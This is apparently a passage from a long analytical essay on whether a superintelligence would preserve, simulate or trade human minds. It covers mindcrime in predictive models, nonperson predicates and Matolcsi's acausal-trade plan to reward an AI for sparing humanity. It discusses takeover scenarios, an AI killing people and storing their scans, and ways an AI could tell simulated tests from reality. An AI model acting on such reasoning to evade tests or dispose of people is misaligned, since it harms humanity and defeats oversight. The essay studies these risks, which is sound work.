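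The commenter seems to be right about resources, since even 5.8 billion reruns would occupy one computer for only a day. But a tiny portion of the host's resources is enough to simulate many people, and 33 reruns would contain more than 400 times as many as are alive today. If those people were conscious, a host with a mild interest in history could create far more human minds than one that uploaded everyone on Earth out of kindness.

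Another commenter objected that keeping humans, even simulated ones, would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the host could think of. This objection is weaker if the alternatives have diminishing returns too. Designed life forms might teach the host ten times as much at first, but after it had studied enough of them, a first look at human history could become the better use of its time. The host would never study human history only if its other research answered the same questions or it already knew the answers. Bostrom thought it quite possible that a mind so much more sophisticated than ours would already know them. The host won't rerun human history even once if the first rerun isn't worth the 15 millionths of a second it would take.

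### Keeping people just in case

Human minds might also be useful in ways that nobody can foresee. One of Sotala's commenters had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought machines would find it very hard to stop depending on life entirely. Vinge also thought they might keep humans as a backup, because people would eventually rebuild the machines if they all disappeared. The backup would have to be people with bodies, because a disaster that destroyed the host's hardware would destroy its uploads too, and any surviving scans would be useless until somebody built a computer to run them. Even if people did rebuild the machines, the next superintelligence might not share the old one's goals.

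*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues more generally that preserving humanity would let an AI change its mind later, since killing everyone can't be undone. Early on, the AI would know much less than it expected to know later, so it should be reluctant to destroy anything it might want one day and couldn't recreate. Some people have put this argument in an open letter to a future superintelligence, and have encouraged others to share copies so that the letter might influence how AIs are trained.

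An AI could accept the argument and still not keep people for long. It would want to work out its best strategy as soon as possible, and doing so might end its uncertainty about whether it needed humans. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* concedes that it is unclear when humans would stop being valuable to the AI, and that they might live at bare subsistence until then.

The host could also preserve the option of using human minds later without keeping anyone alive. One LessWrong user compared humans to bacteria and argued that a vast AI would lose little by wiping people out if it kept a few yottabytes of genomes and brain wiring in cold storage. On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, a few yottabytes (10²⁴ bytes each) would hold electrophysiological models of several hundred million people.

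Running the scans would add almost nothing to their value as insurance, because the host could start them whenever it needed them. It might run a few briefly to check that they worked. Running them for longer could make them less useful. After a million years in her town, Ines would be a very different person, so a host that might someday want a twenty-first-century engineer would do better to leave her in storage.

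Even stored scans might not be worth having if collecting them slowed the host down. On Greenblatt's rough figures, a host that could reach a billion galaxies would give up about a thousandth of a galaxy to scan everyone, and a whole galaxy to preserve the Earth. Suppose humans might one day be worth one galaxy to the host. It would scan everyone only if it thought the chance of this was more than one in a thousand. Even if it were certain, it would gain nothing overall by preserving the Earth.

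The host could give up much less by scanning only a sample of people. A few thousand scans might capture most of the variety in human brains, though this wouldn't help the billions of people left out. The host could also preserve brains chemically and scan them later, when it had better scanners and no need to hurry. This would kill the people but might keep most of the information. A host that wanted the brains only as insurance could keep them in storage until it found a use for them or somebody offered to buy them.

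## Can a superintelligence predict people without creating people?

A superintelligence could come to contain many human minds without deciding to keep any, just by trying to predict what people will do. Any sapient models it made for this purpose would be people, and harming them would be mindcrime. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that runs trillions of conscious simulations of humans to learn about psychology and sociology. It puts them in simulated surroundings, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them once it has learned what it wanted, as laboratories kill rats after experiments.

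Bostrom doesn't think that creating such minds is always wrong, because much depends on how good their lives are. But he points out that the victims could outnumber those of any genocide in history by orders of magnitude. He lists mindcrime among the "malignant" failures of a superintelligence project, the kind that wipe out humanity and allow no second attempt. One reader in *Superintelligence 12*, a LessWrong discussion of that part of the book, objected that mindcrime doesn't belong on the list, since living humans could carry on as usual while it happened, and it could easily happen twice. That seems right, and it makes mindcrime easier to miss, because a superintelligence could simulate and delete trillions of people while looking after everyone on Earth very well.

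### How a model could become a person

Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), compared predicting people with predicting planets. Early astronomers used epicycles, circles that move around other circles, which didn't look much like the real Solar System. Once astronomers understood gravity, they had a better model, which worked by resembling the Solar System part by part. They could calculate the position of a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, along with the other known planets. When the real Uranus strayed from its expected path, they deduced that Neptune existed.

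An AI trying to predict humans might make the same sort of progress. It might start with rules of thumb, such as "hungry people are irritable", and end up with a model that has its own versions of someone's memories, wishes and beliefs. A complete model would also have to predict what people say about their own experiences. If the AI asks its model of Eliezer Yudkowsky who he is and whether he is conscious, the model will answer that he is Eliezer Yudkowsky and seems to have experiences, for much the same reason that the real man would. Yudkowsky thinks such a model may well be a person, though not necessarily the same person as him.

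The comparison doesn't show that such a model would be conscious, since a model can lack the properties of what it represents, as a model of Uranus lacks the planet's mass. But on a functionalist view, a model that reproduces whatever makes people complain of pain may also reproduce the pain.

The number of victims could be enormous, because a good predictor considers many hypotheses. Yudkowsky warns that an AI might try out trillions of models that are people, each of whom dies when the AI finds that the model was wrong. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that nothing limits the AI to one model per living human. If it considered a thousand possible versions of everyone alive to answer a single question, it would run 8 trillion models. Running the same model repeatedly wouldn't reduce the harm if Bostrom and Shulman are right that two runs of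 a conscious program produce twice the experience of one.

Even a trivial question can require some modelling of another mind. Arbital gives the example of following the instructions on a toaster oven, where the reader has to work out what the writer meant.

### Models of whole civilisations

Besides rerunning human history for clues about aliens, a host might model alien civilisations directly. It might suspect that some aliens are nearby and hard to detect. It might think it is living in a simulation and want to know what sort of beings would build one. Arbital suggests it might also care what its decisions lead copies of itself to do inside other civilisations' simulations, which is a consideration in acausal trade. Each of these would give it a reason to imagine in detail how intelligent species arise and what they go on to do.

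A Sentience Institute report on the risks of simulations focuses on those that model at least tens of thousands of minds, which each do some thinking and interact with one another. A model of a planet's whole history would be far larger. In an Arbital thought experiment, you learn that you are in such a model and that its host is about to shut it down because it isn't producing enough useful information.

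Another reader in *Superintelligence 12* argued that if there are 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion apparently real ones, you should be 90% confident that you are simulated. So if you say that simulated people don't matter, you are probably talking about yourself. This argument only works if simulated people have experiences much like ours, and a model that the host built for prediction could be much less detailed than a simulation with such experiences.

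Yudkowsky has a more practical objection to modelling aliens. A detailed enough model of a hostile superintelligence might itself be one. He therefore advises against letting an AI think about distant civilisations in much detail unless its makers have extraordinarily good reasons to trust that it is safe.

### Three ways to predict a prime minister

Suppose a superintelligence plans to offer a prime minister free electricity for her country if she closes its coal mines, and wants to know whether she will accept.

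If the superintelligence has a scan of Ines's brain, it can emulate her. It wakes the upload in a copy of her office, has a simulated ambassador make the offer, and gives her ten minutes to answer. At 10¹⁷ operations a second, the meeting takes 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and a planet-sized computer could run more than 10²² of these meetings every second. The upload is as much a person as Ines is. Even a perfect emulation could answer differently from the real prime minister, who might have quarrelled with her finance minister since the scan. To allow for that, the superintelligence would have to run the upload through many possible mornings.

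Without a scan, the host can use sampling. It studies the prime minister's speeches, votes and letters, and invents 10,000 detailed politicians, any of whom could have left the same record. It makes the offer to all of them. If 7,100 accept, it estimates a 71% chance that she will too. Whenever the real prime minister says something in the negotiations, the host deletes the politicians who would have said something else and replaces them with variations on those who remain. Engineers use the same method, known as a particle filter, to track moving objects such as aircraft. Each simulated politician might be a person, though, so deleting one might do harm.

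The host could also make the same forecast from statistics, without creating a person. For example, it might look up several thousand leaders who received comparable offers and find that 71% of those in a similar political position accepted.

### Working with probabilities

A superintelligence might use something closer to the shortcut even when it wanted a very accurate forecast. Arbital suggests that an AI advanced enough to model humans in detail would usually be advanced enough not to run through possible humans one at a time.

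Suppose 30 things about the prime minister are uncertain, such as whether she slept well and whether her brother-in-law owns a mine. Each is equally likely to move her one point towards accepting or one point away. That makes 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible prime ministers. A host that used sampling would build some of them. But if the 30 influences simply add up, the host can calculate the chance of every possible total directly, as with 30 coin tosses. If she starts 3 points in favour and accepts whenever her final score is above zero, the chance that she accepts is about 71%. The host never has to decide whether she slept well, so it never computes any of the billion possible prime ministers. It can also ignore everything that doesn't affect her answer, such as her taste in music.

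Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in *Nonperson Predicates*. He replied that it would be very convenient if it were true, and asked how anyone could know. A variable that stands for many possible moods is still a working part of the model, and the interacting parts may together be sentient.

The coin-toss calculation is easy because the influences don't affect one another. In a real mind, a bad night might matter only if an adviser criticises the offer, and the criticism might matter only if it reminds her of a promise to the miners. The host then has to follow how each influence changes the rest, and the calculation starts to look like her making up her mind. It could leave out her eyesight, her balance and most of her childhood, and still include her whole argument with herself. The result might be a person with some details left undefined, such as who her brother-in-law is. She could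 still be conscious, just as people with severe amnesia are conscious even though they may be vague about their relatives.

The model also wouldn't have to be as complicated as a human to be conscious. Yudkowsky asks whether the human mind is really the simplest that can be sentient. Bostrom and Shulman think that dogs, pigs and crows are more likely than not to be conscious, so a model that leaves out most of what a human brain does might be conscious too.

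The argument from efficiency also weakens as computing power grows. A host with a planet-sized computer would have enough computing power to simulate people whenever this made its forecast slightly better. Arbital says that with unlimited computing power, the most accurate models of humans would almost certainly involve simulating many versions of them, and that nobody knows how close a superintelligence would come to this limit.

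### Predicting people with today's AI

Researchers can already predict particular people's survey answers without scanning their brains. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to imitate that person and answer questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of attitudes. The model gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were.

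A revised version of the study uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Given both interviews and survey answers, it gets 72.8% of the answers right, against 79.5% for the participants themselves. But boosted decision trees, which add up the results of many short sequences of simple questions, get 72.6%, and it is hard to believe that these contain a person. An emulation from a two-week-old scan would presumably be about as consistent as the participants were, so it would beat the decision trees by only about 7 percentage points on this survey.

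One reason is that a few facts about someone can help predict many of their survey answers. The interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten, and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. If a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work, without knowing what it is like to be that student. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

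The same simulations did badly when money was at stake. The participants played five economic games, deciding, for example, how much to share with somebody else. None of the simulations that worked from a prompt predicted their choices better than guessing that everyone would choose the average amount. The simulated players chose closer to whatever would earn them the most than the real players did.

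A model can also score well without capturing anyone in particular. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether language models could predict people's personality scores from their writing, and found that many of the predictions were close to what the model would predict for anybody. Park and colleagues checked for this by comparing their simulations with a baseline given no information about the person. Simulations given only demographic facts matched the baseline 75% of the time and the actual person 61% of the time. With interviews and survey answers, the figures were 64% and 73%, so the extra detail made the simulations more like particular people.

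*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments used for the comparison. It still predicted choices well when the story in an experiment from its training data was changed from spaceships searching for treasure to magic carpets.

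Centaur was much worse at behaving like a person on its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) tested it on a game with two options, one of which pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 rounds, the odds swap. People notice after several rounds and change their choice. Centaur was good at predicting a simulated player's next choice from the earlier ones, but when it had to play the whole game itself, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice can also get most rounds right, but it would play the game very badly because it would never switch options.

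Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur scored about as well as people when it played another such game alone. Namazova and colleagues agreed that it predicted players' choices well in that game, but found that when more rounds were left, its own play didn't change the way people's does.

How much this weakness matters depends on what a superintelligence wants to predict. To predict the prime minister's next sentence, it can use everything she has said so far, and a shortcut may be enough. To predict how ten years of negotiations would go under a plan it hasn't tried, it has to generate her behaviour and everybody else's, with no real events to correct its predictions along the way. A detailed model would probably help most with a question like that.

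Newer models are better at simulating groups. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, which simulates whole populations of experimental subjects. On 15 studies excluded from its training, Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the effect 90.5% of the time, against about 79% to 83% for rival models. Greater general ability evidently doesn't guarantee a better model of people, since three leading general-purpose models exaggerated the effects more than a smaller one did, and in one study each gave every simulated subject in a group the same answer.

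A host that only needs to know how a country's opinions will split on a question might not have to model any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that can run on a laptop and needs no interviews or individual training records. It gets the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus is more accurate on new questions.

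An accurate shortcut could still be conscious, and these tests can't detect that. Training on people's choices alone also made Centaur's internal states better at predicting brain scans of people doing a task, which may be a hint that it had begun to work like a brain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether matching human behaviour is good evidence of matching human mechanisms, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that predicting behaviour is different from explaining cognition. If both papers are right, high accuracy is poor evidence that a model contains a mind. It is equally poor evidence that the model doesn't, since nobody knows which mechanisms to look for. The decision trees show that fairly good predictions don't require anything like a person, but Yudkowsky's argument was about the best possible predictions.

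### A test for programs that aren't people

To avoid mindcrime, an AI could check its models before running them. *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". The AI would run a program only if it got the first result. The test may return "don't know" for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. Building such a test doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. For example, we could rule out that decision trees are people if we knew of one feature that every conscious thing has and decision trees lack.

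A test that always answers "don't know" never makes a mistake, but it is useless because the AI could never run anything. A test that cleared very small programs would be slightly better. Bostrom and Shulman think that any significant degree of consciousness requires significant computation, so it seems safe to clear programs far too simple to be a mind. But the AI will sometimes want a large and subtle model of a human, and the test must also be able to identify one that isn't a person.

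A superintelligence can't avoid creating people by approving whole categories of program. Arbital notes that even a model of gravity could in principle run a person, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer. The same problem arises for any category flexible enough to include every possible computation.

Even a nearly perfect test might fail, because the AI is looking for the most accurate model. Suppose a thousand of its million candidate models of the prime minister are people. The test blocks 990 of these but mistakenly clears the other ten, along with every model that isn't a person. If the AI picked a cleared model at random, it would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a person. But if the best models of people are themselves people, those ten will be the most accurate ones left, and the AI will choose one of them. Yudkowsky expects such a model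 to be either conscious in a way the test's definition missed or an ordinary person in disguised code.

The test could also do harm by creating people. The easiest way to find out whether a program is a person is to run it and talk to it, but if it is a person, running it has already created one. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that a subtler analysis might create people as well, even if the program being examined was harmless. Each test would therefore have to be checked before use, and the method used to check it would need checking too.

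### Asking the AI to work it out

A superintelligence would presumably understand consciousness far better than we do, but it might create people while learning how to avoid creating them. When a commenter on *Nonperson Predicates* asked why the AI couldn't solve the problem itself, Yudkowsky replied that it would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Suppose its makers tell it not to create anyone whom humanity would count as a person after a thousand years of reflection. An obvious way to find out who would count is to simulate people reflecting for a thousand years. That creates people, and the AI may switch them off when they have given their answer. To carry out the request safely, the AI would need to know what humanity would count as a person before running the simulation.

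Christiano disputed this in the discussion under the Arbital entry. He imagined the first AI that could predict reasonably well how Yudkowsky would answer questions of the form "Might this computation be mindcrime?" It could approve most useful computations and flag the doubtful ones, and Christiano found it implausible that building it would involve much harm. An AI with even a primitive understanding of Yudkowsky's views would realise that he would object to a literal simulation of himself. It could ask humans about borderline cases or avoid them. It could also consider its reasons for running a program, since a program for predicting what somebody will do is more suspicious than most.

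Yudkowsky thought answering such questions well was nearly as hard as building a safe superintelligence. He warned that an AI that tried to learn the answers by brute force might simulate trillions of versions of him. He accepted that an AI could record a lot of what he said on the subject without simulating a person, but thought it might still have little idea how to apply his statements to computer programs.

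Christiano seems more likely to be right about the obvious cases. Training on text is enough for language models to discuss consciousness at length, without anyone emulating a philosopher's brain. They could easily classify an exact simulation of a frightened prisoner as objectionable. Yudkowsky's worry is more serious for strange models that nobody would recognise as people, which a search for accurate predictions might produce.

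None of this helps if the host doesn't care whether it creates people. Christiano remarked that an AI able to crush humanity but unwilling to reason about mindcrime would be catastrophic for other reasons. Such an AI would run whichever model predicted best, so it might contain many sapient models and no uploads. A host that cared about people might run uploads while taking great care not to create anyone by accident.

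People could inspect AIs while they still have some control over them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may need to monitor even an AI's private thoughts. The inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the hardware. It would report whether it had found a crime and then discard its memories of everything else. But it would also need some way to recognise a person.

Arbital also mentions a compromise, in which an AI helps its makers understand consciousness while creating as few people as possible. It would try to keep them happy, or at least free of suffering, and would store them afterwards instead of deleting them. An AI that did this would end up storing people who had never lived outside it.

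## Would it keep human minds to trade with other powers?

A superintelligence that stores human minds might later be able to trade them to another power. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, considers an AI that has killed everyone and whose only goal is to get paperclips. It might have scanned people's brains first and kept the scans, in case it met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might then run the scans and give the people a small territory to live in. Soares thinks this is possible, but he wouldn't want humanity to rely on aliens' compassion.

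Greenblatt gives trade more weight. When asked, he guessed that his case for an AI caring slightly about people rested 60% on trade and 40% on the AI being a little kind. By trade he meant sales to aliens and some much stranger deals with partners the AI would never meet.

### Selling scans

The sale requires aliens within reach. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. If the host and the aliens both set out now at close to the speed of light, they would meet after about 50 million years, which Ines would spend in storage.

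The aliens would also have to want the original minds. If they only wanted amusing humans, they could design some. A buyer for Ines would have to care that she had really lived, as a museum cares whether a painting is by Vermeer. The buyer might be a historian, or a civilisation that regrets extinctions and tries to reverse them.

On Greenblatt's rough figures for Redwood Research, a host that could reach a billion galaxies would give up about a thousandth of a galaxy to scan everyone. If it saw a 1% chance of finding a trading partner, it would gain only if the partner gave it more than a tenth of a galaxy in return, which is about ten billion stars, or more than one for each person alive. An alien civilisation of the same size could give that much if it set aside a billionth of its resources for rescuing strangers. A less generous one might trade for only a few thousand scans, and a host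 that expected this would scan only a few thousand people.

A scan can be copied perfectly, so a host could sell one copy of Ines to a kind buyer and another to a cruel one. Soares expects some aliens to want human minds for alien reasons, and he says that people who insist on expecting something after an AI takeover should expect something weird. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, Greenblatt mentioned aliens who might want a civilisation's minds for rituals, though he doubted they would outbid everyone else.

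### Trading with someone out of reach

Acausal trade works only if each side can predict the other well enough. Suppose two players each choose once, in secret, whether to cooperate or cheat. They do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each gains by cheating, whatever the other does. A clever player might still cooperate with an opponent who can predict its choice and will cooperate only if the player does. But if the opponent is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, in Soares's example, the clever player will cheat, because the rock's move is the same either way.

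Soares thinks humans are too much like the rock. We can't look inside an AI and see how it will treat us once it is powerful, so our decision to build it doesn't depend on that, and it has nothing to gain by repaying us. But a civilisation with a friendly superintelligence might be able to predict how an AI will behave. That civilisation could be a future humanity, or one somewhere else.

*Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes an early plan of this kind. In 2007, Rolf Nelson publicly promised that if people built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate the hostile AIs they might have built instead, and switch off any that destroyed humanity in its simulation. A real hostile AI would then have to consider that it might be one of the simulated ones.

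Nelson's plan was a threat. Soares argues that a well-designed AI would ignore threats, because an agent known to give in to them will receive more. Matolcsi proposes a reward instead. In his plan, a civilisation has built a friendly superintelligence and spread across much of the universe. The civilisation uses a small part of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of the simulations, an AI with other goals takes over, and the civilisation watches what that AI does.

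To earn the reward, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. Before it becomes clever enough to work out whether it is in a simulation, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it does all this, the civilisation reveals itself and gives the AI ten real planets. If the AI starts harming people or investigating the simulation, the civilisation stops it, and the AI can expect at most a computer to live on.

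Now suppose an AI takes over the real Earth and sees exactly what a simulated AI would see. If half of all civilisations succeed, and each of those simulates two takeovers, there are two simulated AIs for every real one, so it should think there is a two-thirds chance that it is simulated. If it spares people in the hope of a reward, they survive, even though it is not in a simulation and will get no reward.

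### Ten planets or two

Suppose the AI wants as many planets as possible and would give up one, the Earth, by sparing people in the real world. If the chance that it is simulated is *p*, sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *p* and loses it one with probability 1 − *p*. It gains planets on average if 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above one in eleven, or about 9%.

Matolcsi would also give two planets to an AI that killed everyone physically but saved their uploads and ran them in a virtual world, as long as the uploads' experiences were like those of the original people. If doing this in the real world used up a whole planet, the trade would be worthwhile only if the AI thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that it was simulated. But if uploads need only a thousandth of the resources that preserving the Earth would take, as Greenblatt's figures suggest,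 a chance of one in 2,000 is enough.

| Chance of being simulated | Expected gain from leaving people on Earth | Expected gain from running them as uploads | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −1.0 planets | −0.0008 planets | Keep nobody |
| 5% | −0.45 planets | +0.1 planets | Uploads |
| 20% | +1.2 planets | +0.4 planets | Leave them on Earth |

The AI switches from uploading people to leaving them on Earth when it gives the story about an 11% chance of being true. So an AI that finds the story possible but unlikely will take the Earth apart and run everyone as uploads. Matolcsi wants people left in their bodies, and means the two planets as a fallback. This smaller offer leads to a worse result for him only between 9% and 11%, where the AI would have left the Earth alone without it. Below 9%, the offer saves people whom the AI would otherwise have killed.

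The reward he proposes also shrinks in proportion to how many people the AI kills while taking over. He doubts this would prevent a violent takeover, because an AI racing against humans or other AIs might bomb a country to improve its chances of getting the whole universe, even if it lost part of a ten-planet reward.

A planet is also probably too low an estimate of what the AI would give up, because it leaves out the delay. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks the AI might lose up to one part in a hundred million if other civilisations are expanding towards it. He would raise the reward to cover whatever the AI expected to lose.

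### Are there enough survivors to pay?

The successful civilisations have to offer at least as much in total as the real AIs give up, however they divide the reward. With ten-planet rewards and a 9% chance of being simulated, there is one simulated takeover for every ten real ones, so the civilisations give ten planets to save ten Earths. They could instead run a tenth as many simulations and give a hundred planets in each. An AI that valued only the expected number of planets would find both options equally good.

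The deal therefore depends on how common success is, and Soares doubts that it is common enough. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. Giving humanity a 20% chance of building a friendly AI doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today. If you don't know whether a bridge can carry a lorry, you might put the chance at 50%, but the bridge will probably hold in nearly all the branches or in almost none. Soares suspects that humanity, too, succeeds in nearly all the branches or in almost none.

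If he is right and we are heading for failure, the branches where we succeed might need 75 lucky coin tosses in a row. There would then be 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², failed branches for each successful one. He estimates that the reachable universe contains roughly that many star systems, so even if the survivors gave away everything they had, they could barely give one star for each world that failed.

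The deal becomes difficult well before success is that rare. The next table again uses Greenblatt's figures, a billionth of an AI's resources for the Earth and a trillionth for uploads, to show the smallest share of their own resources that the survivors would have to give up.

| Failed worlds for each success | To preserve every Earth | To keep everyone as uploads |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | A millionth | A billionth |
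| A million | A thousandth | A millionth |
| A billion | Everything | A thousandth |
| A trillion | A thousand times everything | Everything |

If success is very rare, such as one world in a billion, the survivors don't have enough resources to save anyone's body, but they do have enough to save people as uploads. Trade of this kind is then more likely to produce uploads than living people.

Matolcsi answers that the branches can start earlier than today, because what matters is how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, including human ones that split off from our history 200 years ago. Soares agrees that starting a few decades back helps a lot, since chance events then change who is born. But the survivors in those more distant branches would have many more failed worlds to look after, and less reason to care about ours in particular.

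Matolcsi also argues that Soares can't believe his own figure of 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares's conception was a matter of chance, so chance over the past few decades must have changed humanity's prospects by at least as much as his career has. If his career's effect is smaller than 2⁻⁷⁵, he would do more good by buying malaria nets. Soares replied that his work makes sense because he doesn't know which outcome is already settled, and that he would still care about the outcome even in a fully deterministic universe. That reply doesn't seem to justify a figure as extreme as 2⁻⁷⁵ over several decades. But Matolcsi concedes that the deal would be difficult even at one in a billion.

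Greenblatt suggested spreading the risk among many species. Suppose three planets each have an even chance of losing control to an AI, and the inhabitants of each promise that if they keep control, they will use at most a thousandth of their resources to save those who lose it. If the three outcomes are independent, the chance that a given species dies falls from one in two to one in eight, because all three would have to lose control for it to die.

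Soares objected that the three planets' outcomes may not be independent. If computer science makes AI hard to control on all of them, they may all fail together, and then the promise is worthless. He also thought competent species would refuse to join, as people would refuse to share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a large throat tumour. Greenblatt replied that the smoker could have joined at age ten. Humanity doesn't yet know whether it is like the smoker, and he thought species in that position would want to make the deal before finding out.

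### What would the AI want?

The survivors also have to offer the AI something it values. Soares pointed out in the comments on his essay that some failed worlds will contain paperclip maximisers and others will contain AIs that value giant gold obelisks. The survivors won't know which kind of AI killed the people they are trying to save.

Matolcsi thinks the survivors can avoid this problem by letting each simulated AI develop whatever goals it happens to develop, then rewarding it according to those goals. If one real AI in a million wants obelisks, so will about one simulated AI in a million. A commenter calculated that if it takes 100 yes-or-no facts to specify an AI's goals, the survivors would need an impossible number of simulations to cover every possible set of goals. Matolcsi replied that each civilisation can simulate a few at random, and that together the successful branches will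 cover the possibilities in the right proportions.

Soares then strengthened the objection. Distant simulators can invent any number of plausible doomed civilisations, but almost none of those will ever have existed. An AI that finds itself in one particular detailed history should therefore think it very unlikely that somebody invented exactly that one. Matolcsi answered that the AI can't tell real histories from invented ones any better than the simulators can. Details such as its creators having two eyes, or the strength of gravity on its planet, are just as surprising if the world is real. So if the AI began by thinking it had a two-thirds chance of being simulated, it should keep that estimate.

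Neither persuaded the other, so Matolcsi offered a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded. He accepted that simulators could avoid inventing anyone by finding a real alien species about to lose control of an AI and testing that AI while staying hidden.

Soares still thought the hiding was pointless, because the visitors could introduce themselves to the AI and buy its creators for a star, without any simulation. Matolcsi wanted to keep some simulations because an AI might eventually discover that there were no friendly aliens within reach. But in a sale like the one Soares describes, the people being bought may not like the buyer.

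### Would anyone choose to pay?

A civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence might do better to keep its planets than to trade them to help people elsewhere. Soares guessed that one large universe full of happy people is more than twice as good as two half-sized ones, since more people can enjoy each other's company. If so, the trade would reduce happiness at home by more than it increased happiness elsewhere.

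A commenter on his essay called this astronomically wrong, because hardly anyone gains much from company beyond the first few hundred acquaintances. The commenter would prefer a guaranteed utopia of 100 million people, including family and friends, to a 1% chance of any outcome, however good, and a 99% chance of extinction. Someone with these preferences would gladly give up planets in a good world to save people in a bad one.

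Matolcsi adds that the whole civilisation doesn't have to agree. If it divided the universe equally among everyone now alive, 80 people could provide a hundred-millionth of it between them. He thinks it would be odd for people to warn that AI will kill everyone's children and then refuse to give up a billionth of their future resources to prevent it.

Other commenters doubted that people could bind themselves to such a promise. One compared it to a child vowing to spend all his money on comics and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures, and that his own promise was more like that. But he accepted a warning that firm commitments could expose people to blackmail, and he now promises only to argue for the plan, and to put a significant share of his own resources into it if necessary, unless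 somebody finds a serious new objection.

A modest chance of a large enough reward is worth giving up a planet, so an AI doesn't need to be sure that the person promising the reward will keep his word. The promise matters mainly as evidence of what people in his position tend to want.

### Could the AI see through it?

In his earlier essay, Soares argued that an AI would easily tell reality from a simulation. Reality contains far more computing power than a simulation, so the AI could check whether it can solve a problem that requires a vast computer, such as factoring certain enormous numbers. It could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and see whether prices reacted as they would if millions of real people were trading.

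He had in mind simulations that present-day humans might build. A civilisation with a galaxy's worth of computers could fake much more, and Matolcsi suggests it could even use real planets under artificial skies. The AI also loses its reward if it starts testing whether it is in a simulation. That rule would probably deter an AI that already took the offer seriously. One that didn't might test anyway, or kill everyone without testing.

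Another commenter pointed out that the AI could run simulations too. After conquering the universe, it could simulate its own youth many times and let the simulated AIs carry on without human interference. Its younger self would then have less reason to think humans were simulating it. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, and that the outcome depends on which side would give up more. Some humans would give up ten planets to save one Earth, but an AI that values every planet equally has no reason to make that trade.

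Other simulators might have quite different wishes. One commenter thought that, by the same reasoning, people should stop being mean to crows in case descendants of crows are running our world. Matolcsi considers this much less likely, because some of humanity's successors might be people who remember being afraid that AI would kill their families, while no crow 50 million years ago worried about losing the future to primates.

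A simulation of Earth might be useful for trade even if somebody built it for another reason. Davidson (2026) argues in *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* that any simulation of our period would show who gains power after advanced AI arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade. Somebody who ran it for entertainment could sell that information to neighbours who wanted acausal deals. This gives a host one more reason to simulate human history.

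A commenter replied that nobody has a decision theory sound enough to show that acausal trade works. There are also far too many civilisations to simulate them all, so some might benefit from others' generosity without being generous themselves. Davidson suggested that if every civilisation simulated a million others, each would be simulated about a million times on average, and simulators could reward only those they saw being generous. He wasn't sure that civilisations could reach such an arrangement. Another commenter objected more simply that people produce useful information far more often than they sell it.

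### The people inside the friendly host

Under Matolcsi's plan, a friendly superintelligence could contain a huge number of simulated people. If a million worlds fail for every one that succeeds, and each reward is ten planets, each successful civilisation has to simulate at least 100,000 AI takeovers. With 8 billion people on each simulated Earth, at least 800 trillion simulated people would live through losing their planet to an AI.

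The civilisation could create fewer people by running fewer simulations and offering a larger reward in each. With rewards of 10,000 planets, 100 simulations would be enough, and they would contain 800 billion people. Matolcsi prefers many simulations with small rewards because he worries that a newly powerful AI might not reason like an ideal gambler. It might take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation only if simulated AIs greatly outnumbered real ones. That would require more than a million simulations, containing over eight quadrillion people.

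He takes the moral problem seriously and proposes a rule that everyone the simulators create must end up glad to have existed. Ideally, the simulation would have no victims, because its apparent people would be either philosophical zombies, which behave like humans but have no experiences, or roles played by willing actors from outside.

Zombies may be impossible if functionalism is right. Cruder puppets might fool the AI for a while. But an AI that has just taken over the world will be very good at predicting people and may scan some of their brains, so a puppet might have to be detailed enough to be a person in order to fool it. Actors would avoid this difficulty, but the simulators would need to find billions of volunteers or have each actor play many parts.

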